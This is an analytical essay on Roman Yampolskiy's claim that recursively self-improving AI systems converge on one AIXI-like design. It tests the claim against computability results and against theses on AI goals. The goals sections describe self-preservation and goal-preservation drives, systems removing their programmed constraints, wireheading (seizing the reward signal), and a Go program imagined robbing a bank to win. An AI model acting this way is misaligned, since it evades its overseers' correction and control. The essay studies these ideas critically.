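# Yampolskiy's claim that self-improving AI systems converge on one design

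## What did Yampolskiy claim, and on what conditions?

In 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed that all AI systems that keep rewriting themselves in pursuit of superintelligence will end up with the same software architecture, whatever program they started from. He called this RSI Convergence Theory, after recursive self-improvement. He expected the shared architecture to resemble AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, but to be able to run on a real computer.

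This convergence thesis takes up three paragraphs in a longer survey of self-improving software, and almost every term in it needs some background.

### Self-improvement, short programs and AIXI

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts programs that alter their own code into three levels. Self-modification changes how code looks without making it work better; virus writers use it to get past detection software. Self-improvement tunes a program to its task, as a genetic algorithm does when it breeds and selects candidate solutions, but the basic method stays the same and the gains soon shrink. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the system also gets better at making further improvements, so it can replace its whole algorithm several times. Inventing a faster type of memory might count as RSI, but buying more memory does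 not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself.

Yampolskiy adds that an RSI system may replace most of its source code from one generation to the next. This makes it more plausible that the starting point will not matter in the end, although a system can replace its code and still keep the design choices in the old code.

The program that starts the process is the seed AI. Yampolskiy does not know how large or how capable it would have to be. He guesses that it would need roughly human intelligence but does not rule out less. When he wrote, recursive self-improvement (RSI) was "a purely theoretical concept", and he considered even its possibility unproven. More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun". *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI,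 quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in current systems. These signs are little evidence for or against Yampolskiy's thesis, which concerns where the process ends.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that produces a given output. A string of 10,000 digits made by writing "01" five thousand times has low complexity, because one short line of code can print it. But 10,000 digits from rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no pattern that a program could exploit, so the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole string. The measure does not depend on how long the program takes to run.

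Yampolskiy (2014) had already applied this measure to minds in *The Universe of Minds*. He treats every mind as a program and every program as a string of binary digits, so he can ask how far a mind's description can be compressed. He concedes that no general method exists for computing the answer.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, an agent described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). In each cycle, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Because its world is unknown, it treats every computable world as a hypothesis, with a starting weight that falls exponentially as the world's description gets longer. Each new observation shifts the weights, and at every cycle AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all the worlds consistent with its observations so far.

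Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. But no computer can run AIXI, because the calculation ranges over every possible program. He therefore built a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a length *l* that run for at most a time *t* per cycle. Its computation time is of the order *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup>, so each extra bit of length doubles that time.

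### Where the claim appears

Yampolskiy posted the seed AI paper in February 2015. In July he presented a shorter one, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, at AGI-15, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin. According to a footnote, the shorter paper's material comes from his book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), whose chapter on the limits of self-improving systems has a section on convergence. His companion paper at the same conference, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, contains the classification of self-improving programs but not the thesis.

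The wording of the passage is almost identical in the February and July versions. The only substantive addition in July is a sentence in which Yampolskiy postulates that the systems' goals also converge.

All three publications use the heading "RSI Convergence Theorem", but a theorem needs a proof, and neither paper has one. "Conjecture" would be the usual word. In the text, Yampolskiy calls the idea a "hypothesis" that comes out of a thought experiment, and in the next sentence an "intuition". He also does not define "software architecture" or give a measure of how alike two programs are, so there is not yet a precise statement to prove.

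### The argument, step by step

The reasoning fits into two sentences of the original. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
2. Several self-improving systems eventually reach the limit, probably by different routes.
3. To gain speed, each of them then tries to make its source code smaller.
4. Each eventually discovers the smallest program with that level of ability. If there is only one such program, they have all become the same program.

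Yampolskiy also says that sufficiently intelligent systems might skip the long search and work out the final architecture from basic physics and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. He does not explain how they would do it.

Most of the support he offers is for the upper limit. Earlier in the seed AI paper he surveys work on the physics of computation and concludes that "there are ultimate physical limits to computation", which he considers indisputable. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated such limits for a hypothetical computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that runs as fast as the laws of nature permit. In quantum mechanics, the minimum time a system needs to move from one distinguishable state to another depends on its energy *E*, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is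 Planck's reduced constant. Converting the whole kilogram into energy by *E* = *mc*² gives about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which limits the computer to 5.4258 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. It could hold about 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

That number is still small compared with what AIXI*tl* requires. If Lloyd's machine had been running since the Big Bang and could check one candidate program per operation, it would by now have checked every candidate up to about 227 bits long, or about 28 characters of text. AIXI*tl* needs a search of that kind for every decision. A "practically computable" relative of AIXI would therefore need a much more efficient method than Hutter's bounded version, and Yampolskiy does not describe one.

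Yampolskiy argues that limits on computation also limit intelligence, because more complex systems need more components, and therefore more matter, and the universe has only so much of it. He adds that some limits come from the problems themselves. Checkers, for example, is a solved game, and once a program plays it perfectly, more intelligence won't improve its play. Other problems have no solution procedure at all.

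I would accept the existence of some ceiling on these grounds.

These limits give less support to the later steps of the argument. Lloyd notes that his bound is the same for every computer architecture. It caps the number of operations, whatever program uses them. The bound also grows with mass, so a system with a planet's worth of matter has a lower limit than one with a galaxy's worth, and the best program for the smaller machine may not be the best for the larger. Genewein and colleagues, who list many of the same physical and logical limits, warn that such limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could have a particular ability.

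The ceiling is also in tension with Yampolskiy's definition of RSI. He describes a true RSI system as free of diminishing returns and capable of open-ended improvement, but the convergence argument requires that ability eventually stop improving. He softens this conflict in his conclusion, where he writes that present systems are probably so far below the bounds that a process that eventually halts would still look to us like the production of superintelligence.

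### Three cases in which convergence fails

Yampolskiy makes three exceptions to the thesis. One is that intelligence may have no upper limit, in which case the systems "may not converge", because they would never reach a point where they all have the same ability and can improve only in size and speed. He reports an argument for this possibility at the end of the seed AI paper: if intelligence is the ability to find patterns in data, adding variables can always make a harder pattern. He thinks everyday problems may have some maximum difficulty but those of pure mathematics do not. He doesn't settle whether intelligence has an upper limit.

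Convergence also fails if many programs reach the maximum ability and all have the same Kolmogorov complexity, because shrinking the code then can't narrow them down to one. For example, if two different programs of a million bits each have the highest possible ability and neither can be compressed further, a system that arrives at one would not get any smaller by switching to the other.

The remaining exception covers systems that are not general intelligences and have specialised in different environments. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy asks how anyone could rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. If each plays only its own game, improvement will make them more different. As Genewein and colleagues explain, even AIXI is best only on a weighted average over all computable worlds, and another agent may earn more reward in a particular world.

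In the paragraph before these exceptions, Yampolskiy writes that convergence can come about in a number of ways, depending on one's assumptions, "but in all cases the outcome is the same". Read literally, that contradicts the three cases in which he expects different outcomes. A more charitable reading is that "all cases" means all the ways in which convergence can happen, so that if the systems converge, they converge on a relative of AIXI. This removes the contradiction, but it turns a prediction about every RSI system into one that holds only under conditions that include a ceiling on intelligence, a unique shortest program and a general range of tasks.

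### An optimiser that runs out of improvements

The seed AI paper gives one example of a self-improving process that settles down. Some programs, called optimisers, rewrite human-written source code to run faster, and they can also work on their own code. Yampolskiy, drawing on the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, suggests that the first pass might make an optimiser 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain would be zero. The optimiser has then reached a fixed point, where another pass changes nothing. Yampolskiy presents this as an example of an attractor, a region that a system cannot leave once it has entered.

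The percentages are illustrative, not measurements. More importantly, Yampolskiy classes the example as ordinary self-improvement, the kind with diminishing returns, and not as RSI. The example also follows only one optimiser. To support the convergence thesis, it should show two optimisers with different designs finishing with the same code, since a process can easily have many fixed points, with the starting point determining which one it reaches. Yampolskiy writes of "stable attractors" in the plural when he describes the space of minds, with some below the human level and some above it.

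### Three readings of "the same software architecture"

The strength of the thesis depends on what the systems are supposed to share. They could have identical code, like two copies of one sorting program. They could have the same general design but different code, like two implementations of one sorting method in different languages. Or they could share little more than their abilities, like two programs that can both sort any list but use quite different methods.

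Yampolskiy's text supports each of these readings at some point. If every system finds the smallest program with maximum ability, and there is only one, the result is *identical code*. He needs something close to this when he later speculates about a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker, and about cooperation between distant systems that recognise each other as the same agent. Identical code is a demanding standard. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy counts two minds as different if they hold different information, even if they started with the same design, as with identical twins. He also worries in the seed AI paper that harmless bugs will build up over generations, and two systems with different bugs do not have identical code.

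The phrases "software architecture" and "similar to AIXI" suggest *the same general design*, perhaps with a part that predicts, a part that plans and some way of scoring outcomes, but with the details left free. Most readers would probably take "architecture" to mean this. But the four steps establish a common design only if they establish a common program. If several shortest programs exist, nothing in the argument requires them to resemble one another.

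The weakest reading, and the easiest to defend, is that the systems converge on *the same abilities*. If intelligence has a maximum and every system reaches it, then all of them are equally able, and the steps about shrinking the code are unnecessary. But equally able systems can still differ greatly inside. In the 2014 paper, Yampolskiy makes endless new mind designs by adding a pause after each computational step, each design with a longer pause than the last. The designs differ in speed, but their underlying ability to solve problems can be much the same.

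## Is there a single best program to converge on?

Yampolskiy's systems can end up with identical code only if there is a single best program for them to find. He thinks a ceiling on intelligence is enough to ensure this, except in the case of ties and specialised systems. Several results in the theory of computation suggest that it is not enough. He raised some of these difficulties himself, and the other objections apply general results that were not about his thesis.

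### A ceiling that no program reaches

Yampolskiy argues both for and against a limit on intelligence. Besides the physical limits and the argument from ever harder patterns, he reports the computer scientist Wiedermann's view that future machines will solve the problems humans can solve, only faster and more reliably. Harder classes of problem would need information that no machine can compute.

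Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Shane Legg, treat AIXI as the far end of a continuum of intelligence, which real systems can approach but never reach. Besides the physical and logical limits on computation, they list practical limits on how quickly experiments on living things can be done and how precise measurements can be. Like Lloyd's bound, these limits apply to every design, so they give no reason to expect a single best design.

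The continuum has a formula behind it. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. AIXI has the highest possible score.

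Hutter (2012) drew a similar conclusion from this theory in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, three years before Yampolskiy. He expected competing agents with growing computing power to converge to "a society of AIXIs", or more exactly to agents that try to be AIXI and fall short only because they lack computing power. But the same paper contains an example that counts against a single best program. Hutter points out that tic-tac-toe has many perfect strategies, so two players can make different moves even when neither could play any better.

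AIXI is also an odd target, because no program can reach it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computable agents can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes, but that none can equal it. Similarly, numbers below 1 can be as close to 1 as anyone likes, but there is no largest one. The proof also shows how little the near-best programs need to have in common. It uses an agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first *k* cycles and can do anything afterwards. If each cycle's reward counts half as much as the one before, a table for ten cycles brings the agent within a thousandth of AIXI's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever it does from the eleventh cycle on. Some program contains such a table, although nobody knows how to fill one in.

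Greater ability can also require longer code. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. Anyone can defeat such a program by running it and writing down the opposite of each prediction. The program gets the resulting sequence wrong at every step, and generating that sequence takes hardly more code than the predictor itself. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore be about *n* bits long, or longer. A million-bit predictor can cover sequences with a complexity of up to roughly a million bits, and a two-million-bit predictor can cover more, so a system never reaches a maximum ability at which it could start shortening its code.

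Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that makes convergence harder to defend. It shows that a self-improving program's complexity can grow by only about log *n* bits over *n* rounds of rewriting, or about 20 bits over a million rounds. Most of the information in a powerful final program must therefore come from the seed AI or from data. If it comes from the seed, the final design depends on the starting point. A defender of convergence would have to argue that it comes from data, and that all the systems learn from the same world.

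Legg's paper also contains a good reply to his own result. The sequences that force predictors to be long take an extremely long time to compute. One short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce, which plausibly includes everything a physical process could generate. That program would be a natural point of convergence, but it is too slow to be practical. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each. To predict the 101st bit it needs about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps, which would take Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical limit, about 375 years.

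A simpler reply is that real computers are finite. Only finitely many programs fit into a given memory, so one must have the highest score, or several must tie for it. This guarantees a best program for a given machine, but not one program that is best for all machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes the limit of intelligence itself from the limit for a given amount of resources and from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He writes that an explosion might stop well below the limit of intelligence itself. That leaves open whether all explosions would end at the same level.

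### Short programs and fast programs

Yampolskiy argues that systems at the ceiling shrink their code to run faster. But shorter code is often slower, as in checkers.

One way to play perfectly is to search every line of play to the end of the game before each move. The rules and the search fit into a few pages of code. If a player has three legal moves on a typical turn and a game lasts a hundred turns, there are 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, lines of play. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10<sup>21</sup> times the age of the universe to finish.

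The alternative is to store answers. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2007 solution of checkers Yampolskiy cites, combined search with tables that list the result of each endgame position under perfect play. The board has 32 playable squares, and each piece is a man or a king in one of two colours, so there are at most about 76 trillion arrangements of ten or fewer pieces. At two bits each, a table of them would take up about 19 terabytes before compression, roughly two billion times the size of a ten-kilobyte search program. But a program with the table can stop searching as soon as ten pieces remain, so a system designed for speed should choose the longer program.

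The best reply to this is that the table follows from the rules, so a short program could compute it once and store it, which would keep the source code small. That is true for checkers, but the table would still take up memory. How much to store and how much to recompute depends on how scarce memory and time are, so systems with different hardware would choose differently.

Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in the 1960s, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) summarises the theorem. These problems have an endless series of programs, each faster than the one before, and the programs get longer as they get faster. A system that kept speeding itself up on such a problem would therefore grow. Blum's problems are artificial, though, and ordinary ones may not behave like this.

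Hutter's paper goes on to a result that favours convergence. He considers only programs that provably solve a problem within a provable time. He then builds a single program that runs three processes side by side. One goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that are provably correct and fast. Another computes their time limits. The third, which gets 80% of the computing time, runs the fastest program found so far. If the best provable program has a time limit of *t*(*x*) on input *x*, Hutter's takes at most

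5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time to compute *t*(*x*)) + *c*

where *c* and *d* do not depend on the input. A version of it is also within a fixed number of bits of the shortest provably correct program. So one program can be nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest, and every system could in principle adopt it.

In practice the constant *c* rules this out. It grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it exceeds 10<sup>300</sup> steps. Lloyd's computer could have performed only about 10<sup>68</sup> steps since the Big Bang. Hutter concedes that the constants are tremendous. He also notes that anyone who already has the fastest program can run it, so a system seeking speed has no reason to keep using the general method.

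### The choice of reference machine

Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, which theorists usually fix by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Changing the machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. That difference is negligible for most theoretical purposes, but it can change which program is shortest. If one program is 100 bits shorter than another on one machine, and the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the order may reverse on the other machine.

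The Legg-Hutter score also depends on the choice of reference machine, because K(μ) is defined relative to one. Legg and Hutter choose a fixed machine. AIXI needs a reference machine too, to set its starting weights, and it gets the top score only if it uses the same machine as the score.

Leike and Hutter found that the choice of reference machine matters a great deal. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it. The machine puts most of the starting weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Since the agent never departs, it never sees any evidence against this belief. The construction can be tuned so that AIXI sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from it. If the policy is to get every third bit of a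 sequence right and the rest wrong, AIXI does worse than a coin toss. For some reference machines, even doing nothing is rated as almost the most intelligent policy.

Two systems could therefore both be AIXI, with different reference machines, and behave differently for ever.

With enough data, the choice of machine seems to stop mattering for a system that only observes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice affects prediction only for short sequences, and that a predictor that starts with all of scientific knowledge already has a long one. But an agent's actions affect what it observes, and Leike and Hutter's agent never makes the observation that would correct it.

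Deliberate exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method for it such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. To achieve this, BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so a cautious system might not explore this way.

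Others have looked for a machine natural enough for everyone to agree on. Legg and Hutter suggested the one with the fewest internal states, according to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Leike and Hutter consider admitting only machines that need short interpreters to and from a standard machine, but this just replaces the original choice with the choice of a standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes a mixture of all the machines, which it calls a partial answer, though someone still has to choose the weights.

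### Best on which hardware?

Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in the 1990s, is a standard better suited to real systems. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same hardware would do better in the same environment. Under this standard, it makes sense to ask which program is best, but the answer depends on the hardware and environment. In checkers, for example, a machine with a large memory should use big tables, while one with a small memory should search.

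Hutter had a related worry about his bounded version of AIXI. Ideally, it would use time *t* per cycle and be at least as intelligent as every other agent that does. He thought such an agent might not exist, so he settled for one that needs some multiple of *t*.

The most promising defense of a single best program is that physics might determine the best hardware to run it on. A system that can rewrite its code can presumably redesign its computers too, and the same physical laws apply to all such systems. If those laws allow one best computer, mature systems might all build it, and the choice of reference machine would no longer be arbitrary. This is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody has shown that there is one best computer. Several could be equally good, or different computers could be best for different jobs.

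Even if two systems ran on the same type of computer, their environments could differ. A system beside a star and a system in deep space have different supplies of energy and different things to predict. Someone defending the convergence claim has to assume that both systems face tasks so general that these differences don't matter, which is close to Yampolskiy's own condition that the systems be general intelligences.

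### Proving that a program is the shortest

Suppose that a unique shortest program exists all the same. A system could not, in general, prove that it had found it. The reason goes back to Gregory Chaitin, a pioneer of Kolmogorov complexity, and his argument carries over to programs as follows:

1. Fix a formal system of axioms and rules of proof, and a large number *n*, say one million.
2. Write a search program that goes through all possible proofs, one by one, until it finds a proof that some program *p* has no equivalent shorter than *n* bits. The search program then runs *p*.
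3. The search program needs a fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to specify *n*.
4. If it ever finds such a proof, it does everything that *p* does in about 10,020 bits. According to the proof, that takes at least a million.
5. So if the formal system proves only truths, it contains no such proof.

More intelligence does not help, because the argument holds however the system searches for proofs. Stronger axioms raise the threshold but do not remove it.

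Legg adapted the argument to prediction, and his result counts against Yampolskiy's idea of deducing the final architecture without a search. Beyond a certain level of power, nobody can prove that any given predictor is that powerful. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg puts the threshold at sequences with a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He concludes that mathematics alone cannot lead anyone to the most powerful predictors. The remaining option is experiment, but Yampolskiy himself sees problems with it. He notes that, by Rice's theorem, no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent, and that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above their own level.

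Still, a system can converge on the shortest program without knowing that it has. A program that is nearly the shortest may also be good enough. Hutter points out that a search through provably equivalent programs approaches the shortest of them, although there is never a way to tell when the search has finished.

This is a fair reply, but many more programs count as near-shortest than as shortest. If 20 extra bits are allowed, a single program has about a million variants that differ only in padding. Those variants share a design, but unrelated programs of nearly the same length may have different ones.

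### Which readings survive

Convergence on identical code is the hardest reading to defend, since it requires equal resources, shared hardware and no ties for the best program. Convergence on the same abilities is the weakest reading, but it is not always the safest, because Leike and Hutter's agents share a design and still differ enormously in what they achieve.

| Objection | Identical code | Same general design | Same abilities |
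|---|---|---|---|
| No computable program equals AIXI | Fails, unless resources are equal and no programs tie | Possible, but near-best programs can differ greatly inside | Survives approximately, if resources are equal |
| Short programs can be slow | Fails where memory and time cost different amounts | Weakened, since search and stored answers are different designs | Survives if time is no object |
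| Scores depend on a reference machine | Fails, unless physics fixes the machine | Survives | Fails, unless the systems explore enough |
| No system can prove that its program is the shortest | Possible, but no system could confirm it | Survives | Survives |

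## Would a shared design mean shared goals?

Self-improving systems could end up with the same design and still have different goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Under this thesis, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

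The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which leaves open whether a sand-counter is wise or even fully rational. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, and some of them may be much harder to build than others.

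Yampolskiy's thesis is about where self-improvement leads, so it does not formally contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Agents with almost every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible, even if those that keep rewriting themselves all drift towards one goal, just as marbles released anywhere inside a bowl roll to the bottom. Bostrom leaves room for this when he mentions "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves.

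The orthogonality thesis, which holds that even the most capable agent can have almost any goal, is a problem for Yampolskiy's argument. If the thesis is true and an agent's code contains its goal, then each goal has its own shortest program. Systems that shrink their code will reach the same program only if they start with the same goal or acquire it as they improve themselves.

### One design, any reward

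AIXI shows that an agent's design may reveal little about its goal. It receives its reward as a number from outside, and its definition doesn't specify what the number stands for. One AIXI could be connected to a counter of paperclips and another to a counter of the known digits of pi. Their code would be identical, but one would make paperclips and the other would calculate digits of pi. If each agent had to measure its own success, the counter would be part of its program, and the two programs would differ only in the lines that specify the goal.

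Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses AIXI to defend a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. Any other goal that someone can measure can serve as a reward signal, and both AIXI and its bounded relative, AIXI*tl*, will pursue whatever signal they get.

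Since no computer can run AIXI, Armstrong then turns to agents that could exist. He imagines an AIXI-like designer with some goal G, whose task is to design a real-world agent that pursues G effectively. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must believe this designer would fail, despite its unlimited resources. This makes the claim of impossibility sound implausible, but it does not prove that the designer would succeed.

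He argues that human-level systems could have any goal a human has ever had, because a digital copy of a person would have that person's goals. The range of possible goals could be even wider, because people will pursue almost anything if threatened with death. A program could work the same way if it combined a capable part that aims to survive with a simple monitor that punishes that part whenever progress towards a goal G stalls. The program as a whole would then pursue G.

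To make his case about superintelligence, Armstrong relies mainly on oracles, which are systems that accurately answer questions about the world. A human-level system with goal G could ask an oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best served G. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal G. This is his best argument, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. A critic would have to explain why that ability could serve some goals but not others.

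Armstrong also considers a claim he calls Convergence, that every superintelligence built by humans would end up with one of only a few possible goals. For this to be true, builders with almost any goal would have to fail to pass it on, even if they foresaw the problem and tried to prevent it. He adds that failing to pass on goals would not by itself make them converge. Accidents and faulty code could just as well make them diverge. Yampolskiy's own worry about bugs that build up over generations also suggests that goals could diverge.

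Armstrong refutes only a very strong form of convergence, but that is the form Yampolskiy defends. His thesis covers *all* RSI systems, so if it includes their goals, one system that kept an unusual goal would be a counterexample. A weaker form could still be true, because an argument that strange agents are possible is almost no evidence of how common they will be. Most superintelligences could have similar goals even if a few did not, perhaps because most developers want similar things or because some goals are much easier to build in.

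### Economic drives

Yampolskiy's only direct argument about goals is the sentence he added in the July 2015 paper, where he postulates "goal convergence because of basic economic drives, such as resource accumulation and self-preservation".

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI system would have certain "basic drives" unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same things because those things are useful for almost any final goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. For example, a system that calculates pi and one that makes paperclips both need energy, the first for its computers and the second for its factories.

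These are instrumental goals, which agents pursue because they help with something else. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis in the same paper, and the two are compatible. Shared instrumental goals can even set agents against each other. If one system needs all the matter within reach to make paperclips and another needs it to make computers, they have a reason to fight.

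One item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, counts against Yampolskiy. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. For software, Bostrom considers preserving goals in a sense even more fundamental than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine. The drives Yampolskiy appeals to would therefore tend to preserve differences in final goals between systems.

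They may also be weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

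His test uses an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Each possible world *W* gets a number *D*(*W*) for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent of each other, and no world has an advantage at the start. Sia then chooses the act *A* with the highest expected value,

Σ<sub>W</sub> P<sub>A</sub>(*W*) · *D*(*W*)

where P<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* if Sia does *A*. Between any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, differences can appear. If the desires follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected value of *A* has a standard deviation of

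σ · √(Σ<sub>W</sub> P<sub>A</sub>(*W*)²)

The spread of an act's value is σ if the act is certain to lead to one particular world, and σ/2 if it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Acts with more widely spread values rank highest more often, and also lowest more often, so Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

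Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave more choices for later and towards preserving one's desires. He finds none towards survival, resources or the other items on Bostrom's list. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the separate difficulty that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that desires are random. In his model, knowing that Sia likes a world with a thousand paperclips does not help predict whether Sia would like one with a thousand and one. Real goals are usually more regular, and an agent that always wants more paperclips will usually benefit from more metal. Gallow has shown that instrumental convergence depends partly on what the goals are and does not follow from intelligence alone, but he has not shown that real systems would be indifferent to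 resources. His model does confirm a bias towards preserving desires, which would stop systems with different final goals from coming to share them.

### Keeping goals and removing constraints

Yampolskiy defines an RSI system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the "same goals as the original system". If every generation keeps the same goals, the final system has the goals of the seed AI, so two seeds with different goals lead to final systems with different goals.

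In the seed AI paper, however, Yampolskiy also expects that a system will probably remove "any constraints we programmed into it" as it becomes smarter and more rational. He does not settle whether the code for a system's goals must stay the same across generations, as some stretches of DNA do across many related species.

The two statements are compatible if constraints are not goals. Suppose programmers tell a system to make paperclips and never to leave the factory. The system might remove the second instruction because it interferes with the first, and its final goal would stay the same. On this reading, the paper is consistent but gives no reason to expect final goals to converge. If the system also removes its goals, it no longer fits Yampolskiy's definition, and he does not say what goal would replace them.

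In another passage, Yampolskiy mentions a program's "original goal of getting smarter". If that is the final goal of every recursively self-improving system, the systems end up with the same goal because they started with it. But most developers would presumably want a smarter system for some further purpose, and those purposes differ.

A more interesting route to convergence comes from Yampolskiy's work on wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. He concludes that self-improving systems above a certain capacity will choose to do this. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter and one connected to a pi counter might both abandon their tasks and set their counters to the highest possible number. Yampolskiy does not use this as an argument for convergence. It also would not cover every design, because an agent that wants actual paperclips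 rather than a high counter reading would see that wireheading produces none.

Neither Yampolskiy nor Bostrom asks whether systems that shrink their code would also shrink their goals. The following inference from their premises uses invented numbers. Suppose the code for prediction and planning takes a billion bits, a full description of human welfare takes ten million, and a description of paperclips takes a thousand. A system that made its program as short as possible without losing ability, whatever the program's goal, would replace human welfare with paperclips or something even simpler. All such systems would end up with whichever goal has the shortest description.

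But a system judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. By that standard, the exchange saves about 1% of the code and gives up everything the system is trying to achieve. It would do better to compress the description of human welfare without changing its content, and to look for other savings in the machinery. Systems that reasoned like this might come to share the billion bits of machinery, and therefore the same general design, but their code would not be identical because each would keep its own goal.

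Bostrom allows one exception. An agent has a reason to delete part of its goal if that part is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. A paperclip maker might drop a special rule for paperclips made of a metal that does not exist. Two systems that differed only in such rules could end up with the same goal, but a paperclip maker and a pi calculator could not.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to protect its goal. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it may never be neglecting a goal that it has. Even if this is right, it does not show that agents would switch to shorter goals. They would still need a reason to switch, and faster code is valuable only to an agent that wants to do something with it.

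### Systems that reconsider their goals

The best case for real convergence of goals starts from the fact that people sometimes change their minds about what matters. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A system with general intelligence, as humans have, could also reflect on its ends. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a program that can think that far outside the game could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

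The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system could consider changing its goal but would probably decide against it, because it can only judge a new goal by its present one. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips. That usually means keeping its goal, but it would change if a stronger system threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that fierce competition might push many systems towards nearly the same goal.

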